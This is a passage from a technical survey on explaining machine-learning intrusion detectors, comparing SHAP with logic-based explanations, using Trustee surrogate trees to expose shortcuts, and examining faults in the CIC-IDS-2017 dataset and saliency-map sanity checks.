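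*XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset* (2026) compares XGBoost with a multilayer perceptron on traffic between drones. For individual flows, the explanations gave average delay, variation in delay and the number of relay stations more weight in the perceptron than in XGBoost, especially for two attacks that disrupt routing. The paper attributes the perceptron's lower accuracy to its reliance on these features. The explanations alone cannot establish this, because a less accurate model may use the same features less well. Retraining both models without the three features would test the claim more directly.

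## Checking SHAP against logical proof in 5G intrusion detection

A feature attribution divides a score among the features, but an analyst may also want to know which features were enough to settle the verdict. A logic-based explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's prediction whatever values the other features take. It must also be minimal, which means that leaving out any one value breaks the guarantee. For an input $v$ with prediction $c$, a set of features $X$ is sufficient if

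$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{j\in X} x_j = v_j\Bigr] \rightarrow f(x) = c$$

where $\mathbb{F}$ contains every combination of values that the features can take.

Suppose a detector computes $x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$, so it flags a flow that comes from outside the network ($x_1$) and either opens many connections ($x_2$) or carries a lot of data ($x_3$). For a flow with all three properties, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is sufficient because the detector flags any flow with those two properties, regardless of its data volume. Similarly, $\{x_1, x_3\}$ is sufficient. No single feature is sufficient, and neither is $\{x_2, x_3\}$, because the flow could come from inside the network. The verdict therefore has two minimal explanations.

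The feature $x_1$ belongs to both minimal sets, so changing it alone can reverse the verdict. The same is true of any feature that belongs to every minimal set. If changing it alone could not reverse the verdict, the other features together would be sufficient for the verdict, and some minimal set would leave it out.

### Finding the set in a tree ensemble

The standard method fixes all features at their actual values, then frees them one at a time. Each time, a solver looks for an input that keeps the remaining fixed values but gets a different verdict. If there is none, the feature stays free; otherwise it is fixed again.

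In the example, if we free $x_3$ first, $x_1$ and $x_2$ still guarantee the alert. Freeing $x_2$ as well would allow a flow with neither many connections nor much data, so $x_2$ must stay fixed. $x_1$ must also stay fixed, which leaves $\{x_1, x_2\}$. Starting with $x_2$ gives $\{x_1, x_3\}$ instead. One pass is enough, because freeing more features can only make the guarantee harder to keep. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the number of checks therefore grows only linearly with the number of features. Finding the set with the fewest features requires a harder search.

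For boosted trees, each check finds the lowest score that any input with the fixed values can reach. If that score is above the threshold, the alert is guaranteed. Adding up each tree's lowest reachable leaf gives a quick lower bound, but it can be too low. Suppose one tree adds 3 to the score if a flow has more than five packets and −1 otherwise, and another tree does the reverse. The lowest leaves sum to −2, but every flow gets 3 from one tree and −1 from the other, for a score of 2.

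A solver therefore has to exclude contradictory combinations of leaves. For a random forest, researchers can write the paths and the majority vote as one logical formula. A satisfiability (SAT) solver then either finds an input that changes the verdict or proves that none exists. For boosted trees, they use MaxSAT solvers, which can also optimise a score. Abstract interpretation instead calculates bounds on the score for whole ranges of inputs at once.

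### Why networks cost more

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, summarises how hard it is to find one minimal set. For a single decision tree, the time needed grows polynomially with the tree's size. For random forests and boosted trees, the task is hard in the worst case but manageable in practice. For neural networks, as of 2022, it was hard both in the worst case and in practice.

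Each test in a tree checks one feature, so fixing that feature determines the result. In a network, each unit combines many features in a weighted sum, and fixing one of them rarely determines whether the unit is active. The solver has to handle the arithmetic and consider both cases for every undecided unit. A network with two hidden layers of 200 rectified linear units, the size of Warnecke and colleagues' Android detector, has up to $2^{400}$ patterns of active and inactive units.

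Newer methods can explain much larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) handles image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of units, but it still needs about an hour per image for networks with tens of millions of parameters, even though the way those networks were trained made them easier to verify. *FAME* (2026) uses abstract interpretation to explain a residual network, a common deep design for images, for which exact methods are intractable. Its explanations may contain more features than necessary, but it measures how far from minimal they could be in the worst case. Neither paper shows that its method would work on security networks.

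### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

Researchers have also used logic-based explanations to criticise Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average output among the features. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) constructed classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value.

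One of their examples has four yes/no features. As an illustration, let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ record whether a login passes each of three checks, and let $x_4$ be 1 if the login comes from outside the network. The 16 rows of the truth table fall into three groups:

| $x_4$ | Failed checks | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any number | 0 |
| 1 | Exactly one | 1 |
| 1 | None, two or three | 0 |

An outside login that passes all three checks gets the output 0. Passing them guarantees this output wherever the login comes from, so the only minimal set is $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ and $x_4$ is irrelevant.

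To compute the Shapley value of $x_4$, assume that all 16 combinations are equally common and see how much the average output changes when $x_4$ becomes known:

| Checks already known | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four cases count equally, so $x_4$ receives 0.17 and each check receives −0.12. An analyst who ranks the features by absolute value will put the login's origin first, although it made no difference once the checks had passed.

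The signs of the SHAP values prevent part of the misunderstanding here, because the positive value shows that $x_4$ counted towards an alert, not towards the actual verdict. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a smaller example in which the signs do not help. A numerical model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −0.5 for $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 for $x_2 = 1$. At the input (1, 1), $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. But learning $x_1$ first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These two effects cancel, so $x_1$ receives a SHAP value of 0, while $x_2$ receives 0.25.

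Huang and Marques-Silva proved that, for any number of features from four up, some classifiers have an irrelevant feature ranked top. They gave only loose lower bounds on how many classifiers have such faults, and left their distribution an open question. The proofs do not show how often a trained intrusion detector would mislead an analyst in this way.

### Different questions, different scores

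One reply is that the two methods have different purposes. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) write in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* that SHAP estimates how much each feature influences the output, while logic-based methods find the features and values that justify it. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) acknowledge a similar objection to earlier criticisms, that some explainers are meant to rank features, not to select a sufficient set. They respond that Shapley values are supposed to give zero to a feature that has no influence, and that an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

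That answer relies on two meanings of "influence". The login's origin has no influence on the verdict once the three checks have passed, but it influences the average output when some checks are unknown. The Shapley value correctly measures the second kind. The counterexamples refute the common reading of a high value as "this feature was needed for the verdict", but they don't refute the Shapley value as a way of dividing the output's difference from the average among the features.

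The critics have since proposed a corrected score that measures the first kind. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) keep the Shapley formula but replace the average output with

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the login example, the three checks now receive ⅓ each and the origin receives 0. For the detector $x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$ at (1, 1, 1), the corrected scores are ⅔ for $x_1$ and ⅙ for each of the others, compared with ordinary Shapley values of 0.46, 0.08 and 0.08. An irrelevant feature always gets zero, but a set of features that makes the prediction 99.9% likely has the same value as an empty set.

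The corrected scores are at least as hard to compute as the ordinary ones. A program called nuSHAP estimates them from random orders of the features. For complex models, it checks whether a set of features is sufficient using only a sample of inputs, so the guarantee no longer covers all inputs.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings of nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets. Their measure of overlap gives more weight to the top few features and cannot exceed about 0.97 in their setup. With SHAP values ranked by size, the average overlap was 0.08 to 0.43 for boosted trees and zero for a network that recognises handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings, but the overlap was 0.69 and 0.84 for the two decision trees. Those two values may be high partly because the datasets have few features.

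### SHAP and VoTE-XAI on 5G alerts

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared the two kinds of explanation on alerts from fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, using TreeSHAP and VoTE-XAI, a logic-based explainer that Nadjm-Tehrani had helped develop. VoTE-XAI frees features one at a time and checks each step by abstract interpretation.

They trained XGBoost, with 100 trees up to ten levels deep, on each of three datasets:

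| Dataset | Attacks | Records | Features | Attack types | Benign test records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | Floods and port scans | 1,215,890 | 92 | 8 | 37 of 95,833 |
| MSA | Abuse of the signals that manage phones' connections | 25,160 | 478 | 21 | 34 of 186 |
| PFCP | Floods of session commands inside the 5G core | 7,199 | 83 | 4 | 2 of 411 |

On MSA, the accuracy of 99.2% hides a false alarm rate of 18%, because only 186 of the 5,032 test records were benign.

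The researchers chose 268 correct alerts, spread evenly over the attack types they studied, which included ten of the 21 in MSA. They counted every feature with a positive value in each SHAP explanation, and the features in one minimal set for each VoTE-XAI explanation. They measured running times on a larger sample of 3,600 alerts.

| Dataset | Features listed, SHAP | Features listed, VoTE-XAI | Seconds per alert, SHAP | Seconds per alert, VoTE-XAI |
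|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 20–25 | 6–15 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| MSA | 59–90 | 27–41 | 0.034 | 0.0017 |
| PFCP | 16–20 | 4–6 | 0.030 | 0.001 |

VoTE-XAI's lists were shorter than SHAP's on all three datasets. However, the SHAP count includes features with tiny positive values, and an analyst can stop after the top five. With VoTE-XAI, the analyst has to read the whole minimal set, because dropping any feature loses the guarantee, and 27 to 41 signalling fields are still a lot to read.

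The difference in speed may come from how the researchers ran SHAP. In Tolay's experiments, TreeSHAP took about 0.0003 seconds per XGBoost verdict, faster than VoTE-XAI in this study. The models and computers differed, but a hundredfold gap suggests that much of the 0.03 seconds SHAP took here is the fixed time needed to start each explanation. The results still show that a logical proof for a boosted-tree detector can be fast enough for live alerts.

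Finding all the minimal sets takes longer. VoTE-XAI needed 0.5 to 9 seconds per alert on 5G-NIDD and 0.6 to 1.8 seconds on PFCP, and found hundreds of sets for each alert. On MSA, the full search took about 17 hours for an average attack type, so the researchers imposed a one-hour limit. They say logic-based explanations can generally be computed in polynomial time, but according to Marques-Silva, this is true for single trees and not for ensembles.

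Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also found VoTE-XAI more stable than SHAP, meaning that its explanations varied less between alerts of the same attack type. But they measured SHAP's stability by how widely a feature's SHAP value varied, and VoTE-XAI's by how often a feature appeared in the minimal sets. During SYN floods, which overwhelm a server with connection requests, the SHAP value of average packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28, but the feature could still have ranked near the top for every alert. A fair test would compare how much each method's list of features changed between alerts.

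### The features that SHAP missed

All of SHAP's top-ranked features also appeared in VoTE-XAI's explanations, so SHAP did not add any important feature that the proofs lacked. The disagreement was in the other direction:

| Feature | Attack | Share of minimal sets | Mean SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| dTtl (time-to-live of returning packets) | SYN scan | 97% | 0 |
| TotBytes (total bytes) | SYN scan | 91.6% | 0 |
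| ECO (ping request) | Slow-rate denial of service | 92.3% | 0.24 |
| Fwd IAT Min (shortest gap between sent packets) | PFCP duplication flood | 92.7% | 0.80 |
| Bwd Pkts/s (returning packets per second) | PFCP duplication flood | 33.9% | 0.0023 |
| Flow IAT Max (longest gap between packets) | PFCP duplication flood | 33.7% | 0.0009 |

The methods agree on the shortest gap between sent packets. They disagree most clearly in the first two rows, though both could be right. A feature that belongs to every minimal set can reverse the verdict on its own, but perhaps only at a value that real traffic rarely has. VoTE-XAI must consider that value however rare it is, while SHAP gives it little or no weight. Negative SHAP values may also play a part. The study ignored them, and its reported values start at 0, so some features with a value of 0 may have counted against the alert.

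The last two rows are weaker evidence that SHAP missed something. Their two features, and another that measures how much the gaps between packets vary, each appear in about a third of the minimal sets. That pattern would fit a model that needs any one of the three, in which case none is indispensable.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani argue that several of the missed features match known signs of attack. One is the time between a connection request and its acknowledgement, which appears in 86% to 94% of the minimal sets for SYN floods and two kinds of port scan. This is reasonable for a SYN flood, which abuses that exchange, but one of the scans uses UDP, which has no such exchange. The ping marker is also a doubtful sign of slow-rate attacks on web servers, since web connections do not contain ping requests.

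### What the guarantee covers

Such features may appear in a proof because the solver also considers traffic that cannot exist. The small detector from the previous section multiplies $t$ (the flow uses TCP) by $s$ (it contains a SYN flag). For a TCP flow with a SYN flag, the minimal set is $\{t, s\}$, because the solver considers a flow with a SYN flag but without TCP. Once the solver receives the rule that only TCP flows have SYN flags, $\{s\}$ is sufficient. Adding rules never invalidates a guarantee, because the guarantee then has to hold for fewer inputs, but it can make some of the listed features unnecessary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* lists the ability to add such rules as a strength of these methods, but Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani do not report using any.

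If six feature values guarantee a 5G-NIDD alert, an attacker who changes only the other 86 features cannot evade the detector. SHAP does not provide this assurance. However, if those values include continuous measurements such as duration or packet size, the guarantee applies only to flows with exactly the same measurements. Trees would allow a broader guarantee that covers every value between two neighbouring thresholds.

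The guarantee also doesn't make up for a flawed detector. The flow sequence number, Seq, is in every minimal set for seven of the eight 5G-NIDD attack types and has the highest SHAP values overall. If Seq numbers the flows in the order the testbed recorded them, it shows when an attack took place but nothing about what the attack did. Both explainers would then be right that the detector relies on Seq, but that reliance would be an artefact of how the data was recorded.

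For the 37 false alarms on 5G-NIDD, the minimal sets often included Seq but lacked the time-to-live and handshake features that appeared for real attacks. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest that an expert could use this difference to give such alerts lower priority, though 37 flows are too few to test the idea. VoTE-XAI can prove why the detector flagged each of the 34 harmless MSA records as rigorously as it can for a real attack, so a proof alone does not distinguish false alarms from real attacks.

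## Extracting a decision tree from a black-box intrusion detector

Feature attributions and minimal sets explain one alert at a time. An analyst could read hundreds of these explanations without noticing that the detector relies on the same quirk of its training data every time. A global surrogate is a readable model that imitates the whole detector. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) describes an early general method, which generates new inputs, records the black box's outputs and trains a decision tree on both. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a program that extracts such trees from models of network traffic and helps experts check whether the model learned the wrong thing.

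### How Trustee builds its tree

Trustee needs only a dataset, normally the training data, and the model's output for each record. It works in six steps:

1. Run the model on every record and use its outputs as labels in place of the true ones.
2. Draw a random sample of the records, train a decision tree on part of it and test the tree on the rest.
3. Add another copy of each test record on which the tree and the model disagree, so that later samples contain more of these cases.
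4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $N$ times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the one that best reproduces the model's outputs.
5. Prune this tree to the $k$ branches that cover the most records.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 $S$ times and output the pruned tree that agrees most, on average, with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with samples of 30%, $N = 50$, $S = 10$ and $k = 10$. With these settings, Trustee trains 500 trees, prunes ten of them and outputs one.

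In the last step, Trustee outputs the tree with the highest average agreement with the others, which protects against an unlucky sample. Suppose trees A and B give the same output on 98% of records, B and C on 86%, and A and C on 85%. The average agreement is 91.5% for A, 92% for B and 85.5% for C, so Trustee outputs B. When Jacobs and colleagues extracted 50 trees from one detector without this step, most agreed closely with the rest, but a few had an average agreement of only about 80%. Agreement is based only on outputs, so two trees can agree perfectly while using different features.

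Unlike LIME and KernelSHAP, Trustee runs the model only on records from the dataset, so it does not depend on scores for impossible traffic. But El-Mahmoud and colleagues' theorem implies that two detectors that label the whole dataset identically will get the same tree, given the same random draws. If two features always occur together in the data, the tree cannot show which of them the detector uses.

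Trustee presents the tree in a trust report, which an expert checks for three problems. If a few features are enough to classify most of the traffic, the model may have learned a shortcut, or the task may just be easy. If the model is just as accurate after retraining without its most important features, it may be exploiting accidental correlations, or the remaining features may carry the same legitimate information. The report also plots the feature values in the main branches, so the expert can judge whether real traffic would look the same.

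### What 99% agreement can hide

Suppose a detector labels 100,000 flows and a surrogate tree imitates it as follows:

| Detector's label | Flows | Tree's label |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90,000 | Benign |
| Flood | 9,000 | Flood |
| Data theft | 1,000 | Benign |

The tree agrees with the detector on 99% of the flows but is wrong about every case of data theft, so an analyst cannot use it to learn how the detector recognises data theft. The surrogate for a random forest on the Drebin data had the same weakness, because few of the apps were malicious.

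Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity by the F1 score, treating the model's outputs as the correct answers. In the example, F1 is 0.994 for benign traffic, 1 for floods and 0 for data theft. The average is 0.985 if the classes are weighted by size, which hides the tree's failure on data theft, and 0.66 if they are weighted equally.

Real datasets can be even more imbalanced. In the original version of CIC-IDS-2017, web attacks, botnet traffic, infiltration and Heartbleed together account for 4,183 of 2.83 million flows. A tree could miss all of them and still agree with a perfect detector on 99.85% of the traffic. Pruning makes this more likely because it keeps the branches that cover the most records. Jacobs and colleagues reduced the problem for this dataset by repeating records from the small classes until the classes were balanced. An expert can also calculate fidelity separately for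 each attack type.

### A network that recognised packet headers

The first case in the Trustee paper is a convolutional network that distinguishes virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic. It reads the first 784 bytes of each session, and its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee extracted a tree with three comparisons that reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data, for a fidelity of 1.00.

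The tree's first comparison was whether byte 49 is at most 17. Jacobs and colleagues had to inspect the raw packets to find out what this meant. All the non-VPN recordings began with an Ethernet header, which holds the hardware addresses of the sending and receiving machines, but about 90% of the VPN recordings had no such header, so byte 49 usually held different information in the two classes. In most VPN samples, it was the protocol number, which is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. In the other samples, it was part of a hardware address and was usually larger than 17, so the comparison separated the classes by a difference in how people had recorded the traffic.

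Jacobs and colleagues then altered the VPN samples so that the three bytes in the tree resembled those of non-VPN traffic. The tree would have misclassified all of these samples, but the network's accuracy did not change. Its performance fell only when they altered whole ranges of bytes:

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
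| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The tree matched the network perfectly on the test data without identifying the bytes the network needed. It was useful because it directed the experts to the headers. The evidence that the network depended on the start of the recording came from altering the input. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the altered samples were so unusual, but a network that recognised VPN traffic by its content should still have done better than a coin flip.

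### A forest that missed every new attack

The second case is a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, with 78 hand-designed features per flow. It identifies 13 kinds of attack, including Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw in encryption software. The attacker sends a short message but declares a much larger size, and a vulnerable server fills its reply with data from its memory.

Trustee's unpruned tree had 899 nodes, too many to read. Pruned to three branches, it separated Heartbleed from everything else by checking only whether the server's largest packet exceeded about 12,000 bytes, which makes sense because the attack produces oversized replies. The other two branches identified password guessing by the port number of the service under attack, which Jacobs and colleagues consider a likely shortcut.

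When the researchers removed packet size from the data, the total time between the server's packets distinguished Heartbleed from other traffic almost as well. This was because the attacker in the recordings had kept the connection open between messages, which the attack does not require. The researchers therefore used the same tool to generate 1,000 new Heartbleed flows, closing the connection after the server's reply, and the random forest detected none of them.

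This result also shows that the tree's fidelity of 0.99 on the original traffic did not carry over to a realistic variation of it. The new flows had about the same maximum packet size as the old ones, so the tree's first rule should have caught them.

### Single bits that gave the attacks away

In the third case, nPrintML, software selects the learning method automatically, so the classifier is not clearly a forest or a network. It takes 4,480 features as input, each representing one bit of a packet header. On CIC-IDS-2017, nPrintML had an F1 score of 0.999, and the tree that Trustee extracted from it had a fidelity of 0.99.

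The top branches used bits of the time-to-live field, a counter that each router reduces by one. The benign traffic came from inside the test network and the attacks from outside. Most attacks came from a computer running Kali Linux, which starts the counter at 64, while the distributed flood came from Windows 8.1, which starts it at 128. The model could therefore identify the attacks by the machines that launched them.

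Removing these bits did not help. The researchers kept removing prominent fields and retraining until only the TCP options were left, and the F1 score was still 0.990. They then tested the original model on traffic from their university's network, using alerts from Suricata, a rule-based detector, as labels. Its average F1 score was 0.28. It detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows and 14% of the port scans. Most scans in the training data consisted of a single packet, so the model had learned to identify scans by the absence of a second packet, but most scans on the university network had a second packet.

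### Feature-based models were not spared

Jacobs and colleagues found problems in other published models too. The table lists the five cases that deal with security or with identifying devices by their traffic:

| Task | Black box | Input | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise VPN traffic | Convolutional network | Raw bytes | Shortcut |
| Detect Heartbleed | Random forest | Flow features | Fails on a new variant |
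| Detect attacks | nPrintML | Header bits | Accidental correlations |
| Detect anomalies (Kitsune) | Group of neural networks | Traffic statistics | Fails on unfamiliar traffic |
| Identify household devices | Random forest | Features including port numbers | Likely shortcut |

Both random forests had problems, so hand-made features and a tree-based model did not prevent shortcuts. The hand-made features did make the trees easier to read, because an expert can judge a rule about port numbers immediately, while the rule about byte 49 made sense only after someone inspected the packets.

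In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), the Trustee team extended the count to nine models from eight reproducible papers. None met their standard for credibility, which requires that a model work in new settings and that people understand how it decides. They traced every failure to the training data. Their search was informal and covered only models with F1 scores close to 1, which are the most likely to have learned a shortcut. The result therefore does not show how common such failures are across the field.

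### One shortcut is enough, and none proves nothing

According to Jacobs and colleagues, a single shortcut confirmed with Trustee shows that a model cannot be trusted, but finding none does not prove the model trustworthy. Trusting a model means expecting it to work on traffic beyond its test data, and one realistic failure contradicts that expectation. Confirming it would require ruling out every possible shortcut, which nobody knows how to do for an arbitrary model.

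A suspicious rule in the tree needs to be confirmed by testing the model itself. In the VPN case, changing the three bytes used by the tree had no effect on the network's output. A sensible tree from Trustee also doesn't show that the model is sound, because the tree describes behaviour on one dataset, pruning removes the rarer branches, and an expert may accept a rule that only seems sensible. For example, the forest failed even though the tree's rule about large Heartbleed replies was sensible.

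When Trustee finds a shortcut, collecting new data may remove it. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a platform for collecting network data in repeated rounds. In the first round, Trustee produced trees with identical top branches for four different models, all of which relied on the time-to-live field because the university's flat network structure gave almost all the machines generating benign traffic the same value. The next round exposed a second shortcut, based on a setting in the server's first reply. After another change to the data collection, the trees showed no obvious shortcuts. This is progress, but it doesn't prove that the final models are sound, since the trees can miss shortcuts.

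### Faults in the datasets

El-Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of explainers also used traffic from CIC-IDS-2017, the dataset used in the Heartbleed and nPrintML cases. Some of the dataset's faults come from how its creators staged the attacks, and others from how they processed the recorded traffic.

*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) traced many of the processing faults to CICFlowMeter, the software that produces the flow records. It ended a flow at the first FIN flag, but this flag means only that one side has finished sending, and a TCP connection normally ends when both sides have sent it. The leftover packets became separate flows with the original connection's label, and these fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

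The labels were also unreliable because they depended only on the attacker's and victim's addresses and the time of day. If a bot failed to connect to its operator, the empty flow still counted as botnet traffic. One denial-of-service tool was also faulty and signaled the server to close each connection it was supposed to keep open.

Engelen and colleagues repaired the software, rebuilt the flows and added the label "attempted" for attack flows that contained no data from the attacker. They then trained a random forest on the original and corrected versions, counting attempted attacks as benign.

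| Attack | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | Forest's F1, original | Forest's F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 both times because the affected classes are so small. The fidelity example had the same problem, but here the overall score obscures the detector's own errors.

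For Slowhttptest, the forest's score hardly changed after the correction, but the forest began to use the time between packets. A human analyst would look for this too, since the attack sends fragments of a request at intervals. The botnet result is less reassuring, because the forest may partly have learned the new labelling rule. In the original data, it had recognised botnet traffic by RST flags, which indicate a refused or broken connection. The correction moved the failed connections to the benign class, and the absence of RST flags then became an important sign of botnet traffic.

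*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports further faults, including duplicated packets, misordered packets and unlabelled attacks. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the analysis to the successor dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), researchers can now choose between improved versions of both datasets and LYCOS-IDS2017, which a different team extracted from the 2017 recordings with its own software. Even the repaired CICFlowMeter differs from the tools that network operators use, because it lacks the standard time limit for splitting long connections (*Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, 2024).

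The corrected dataset has new labels and was made with new software, but it still records the attacks carried out in 2017. It contains the same 11 Heartbleed flows, and most of the attacks come from one Kali Linux machine outside the network.

### Should the detector itself be readable?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start, rather than black boxes explained afterwards. As Jacobs and colleagues summarise her argument, post-hoc explanations are often unreliable and can mislead, whereas people can inspect a linear model or a decision tree directly. Rudin also disputes the common claim that black boxes are more accurate.

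The VPN case supports this view. If a tree with three comparisons reproduces every decision the network makes on its test data, the network has no demonstrated advantage over the tree. But a tree trained directly on those bytes would probably have learned the same shortcut, although the shortcut would have been easier to see.

Jacobs and colleagues reply that readable models are generally impractical for network data because the relevant patterns are so complex that trained black boxes increasingly have to find them in place of experts. Willinger and colleagues took a milder position in 2025. They agreed with much of Rudin's reasoning but noted that, for many network problems, experts cannot agree on which features to use. They added that it is often hard to train a tree from scratch that is both accurate and small, and suggested that a tree extracted from a black box can balance the two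 better because the black box guides its training. Experts might also learn new detection strategies from the extracted tree.

The point about features concerns the input more than the model, so it is a reason to let a network search raw data for patterns, but not to prefer a black box once people have chosen 78 flow features. It is also weaker because the black boxes in these cases mostly found artifacts of how the data was made, rather than patterns that experts had missed.

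Recent results suggest that readable models can be accurate on flow features. Tolay's single decision tree performed nearly as well as the larger models except in false alarms. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector made entirely of rules. During training, a neural network learns ranges of feature values that enclose the benign traffic to each server, such as a mean packet length between 120 and 860 bytes. The finished detector uses only these ranges. It flags any flow that fits no rule and explains the alert by listing the conditions that the flow violates in the nearest rule.

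IDSForge had F1 scores of at least 98.79% on six datasets, roughly matching or exceeding those of two deep networks trained on labelled attacks. Its explanations match its decisions by construction. Fu and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on benign flows, which flags traffic it cannot reconstruct well, and used Trustee to build decision trees that imitate it. The trees agreed with the autoencoder on only 47% to 60% of flows. Trustee was at a disadvantage because it received only benign flows, so it had few examples of traffic the autoencoder would flag. Another surrogate method reached 93% to 95% agreement under the same conditions.

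For CIC-IDS-2017, however, IDSForge needed 15,850 rules. An analyst can easily read the one rule that explains an alert, but reviewing them all at one a minute would take 264 hours. Checking the whole detector for shortcuts therefore poses much the same problem as with a black box, and might require a surrogate even though each rule is readable.

High scores on these datasets are also weak evidence for any model. In *Castles Built on Sand*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) tested a very simple detector, which compares each feature with one threshold and averages the results. On Engelen and colleagues' corrected version of CIC-IDS-2017, its AUC was between 0.965 and 1.0 for every attack type they tested. This supports Rudin in that such data don't require a complex model, but it doesn't show that simple models would suffice on real networks, where attacks vary more. When D'hooge and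 colleagues combined several datasets from the same institute, the AUC for distributed floods fell from 0.999 to 0.842.

Attacks that are missing from the training data provide a harder test. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, started from the improved version of CIC-IDS-2017 and removed another 384,774 flows that were exact duplicates or had conflicting labels. Four detectors caught at least 99.9% of familiar attacks at a false alarm rate of about 1%. Zaro then retrained them with one family of attacks left out at a time and measured how much of that family they caught:

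| Detector | Average detection of the missing family |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 22.8% |

All four models received the same flow features, so the differences in their results come from the models and their training. The forest did far better than the networks in this test, although the results on familiar attacks had not suggested it would. None of the four is readable, so the test does not show whether a readable model would do as well.

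IDSForge has passed a similar test. After training only on Monday's benign traffic from CIC-IDS-2017, it had an F1 score of 97.55% on attacks from the rest of the week. But Fu and colleagues apparently used the uncorrected release of the dataset, since their flow counts match it. IDSForge also learns separate rules for each server, so its score may depend partly on which servers the attackers targeted.

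## General tests and theorems on feature attributions

Researchers outside security have studied attributions mostly on image classifiers, where each pixel is a feature and a heat map called a saliency map shows the attributions. Some of their results apply to any model, while others depend on the layers of a network or on neighbouring pixels being similar.

### Scrambling the network

If a network loses everything it has learned, explanations of its decisions should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) based two tests on this idea. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compared each new explanation with the original. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network has not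 learned how images relate to their correct labels, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the patterns that the last convolutional layer detects. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. In the first test, their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were random. Guided Backpropagation follows the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every rectified linear unit. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which Nie and colleagues found that this procedure partly reconstructs the input image. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

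For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. After they randomized many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

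Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an early version of the test in *A Note About*, tracing the apparent failure of Integrated Gradients to the baseline and the missing signs. They co-invented the method, but their argument is easy to check. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the network computes. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, so the explanations of two unrelated networks automatically agree on most pixels. When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the other pixels, still without signs, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives a similar correlation, 0.42.

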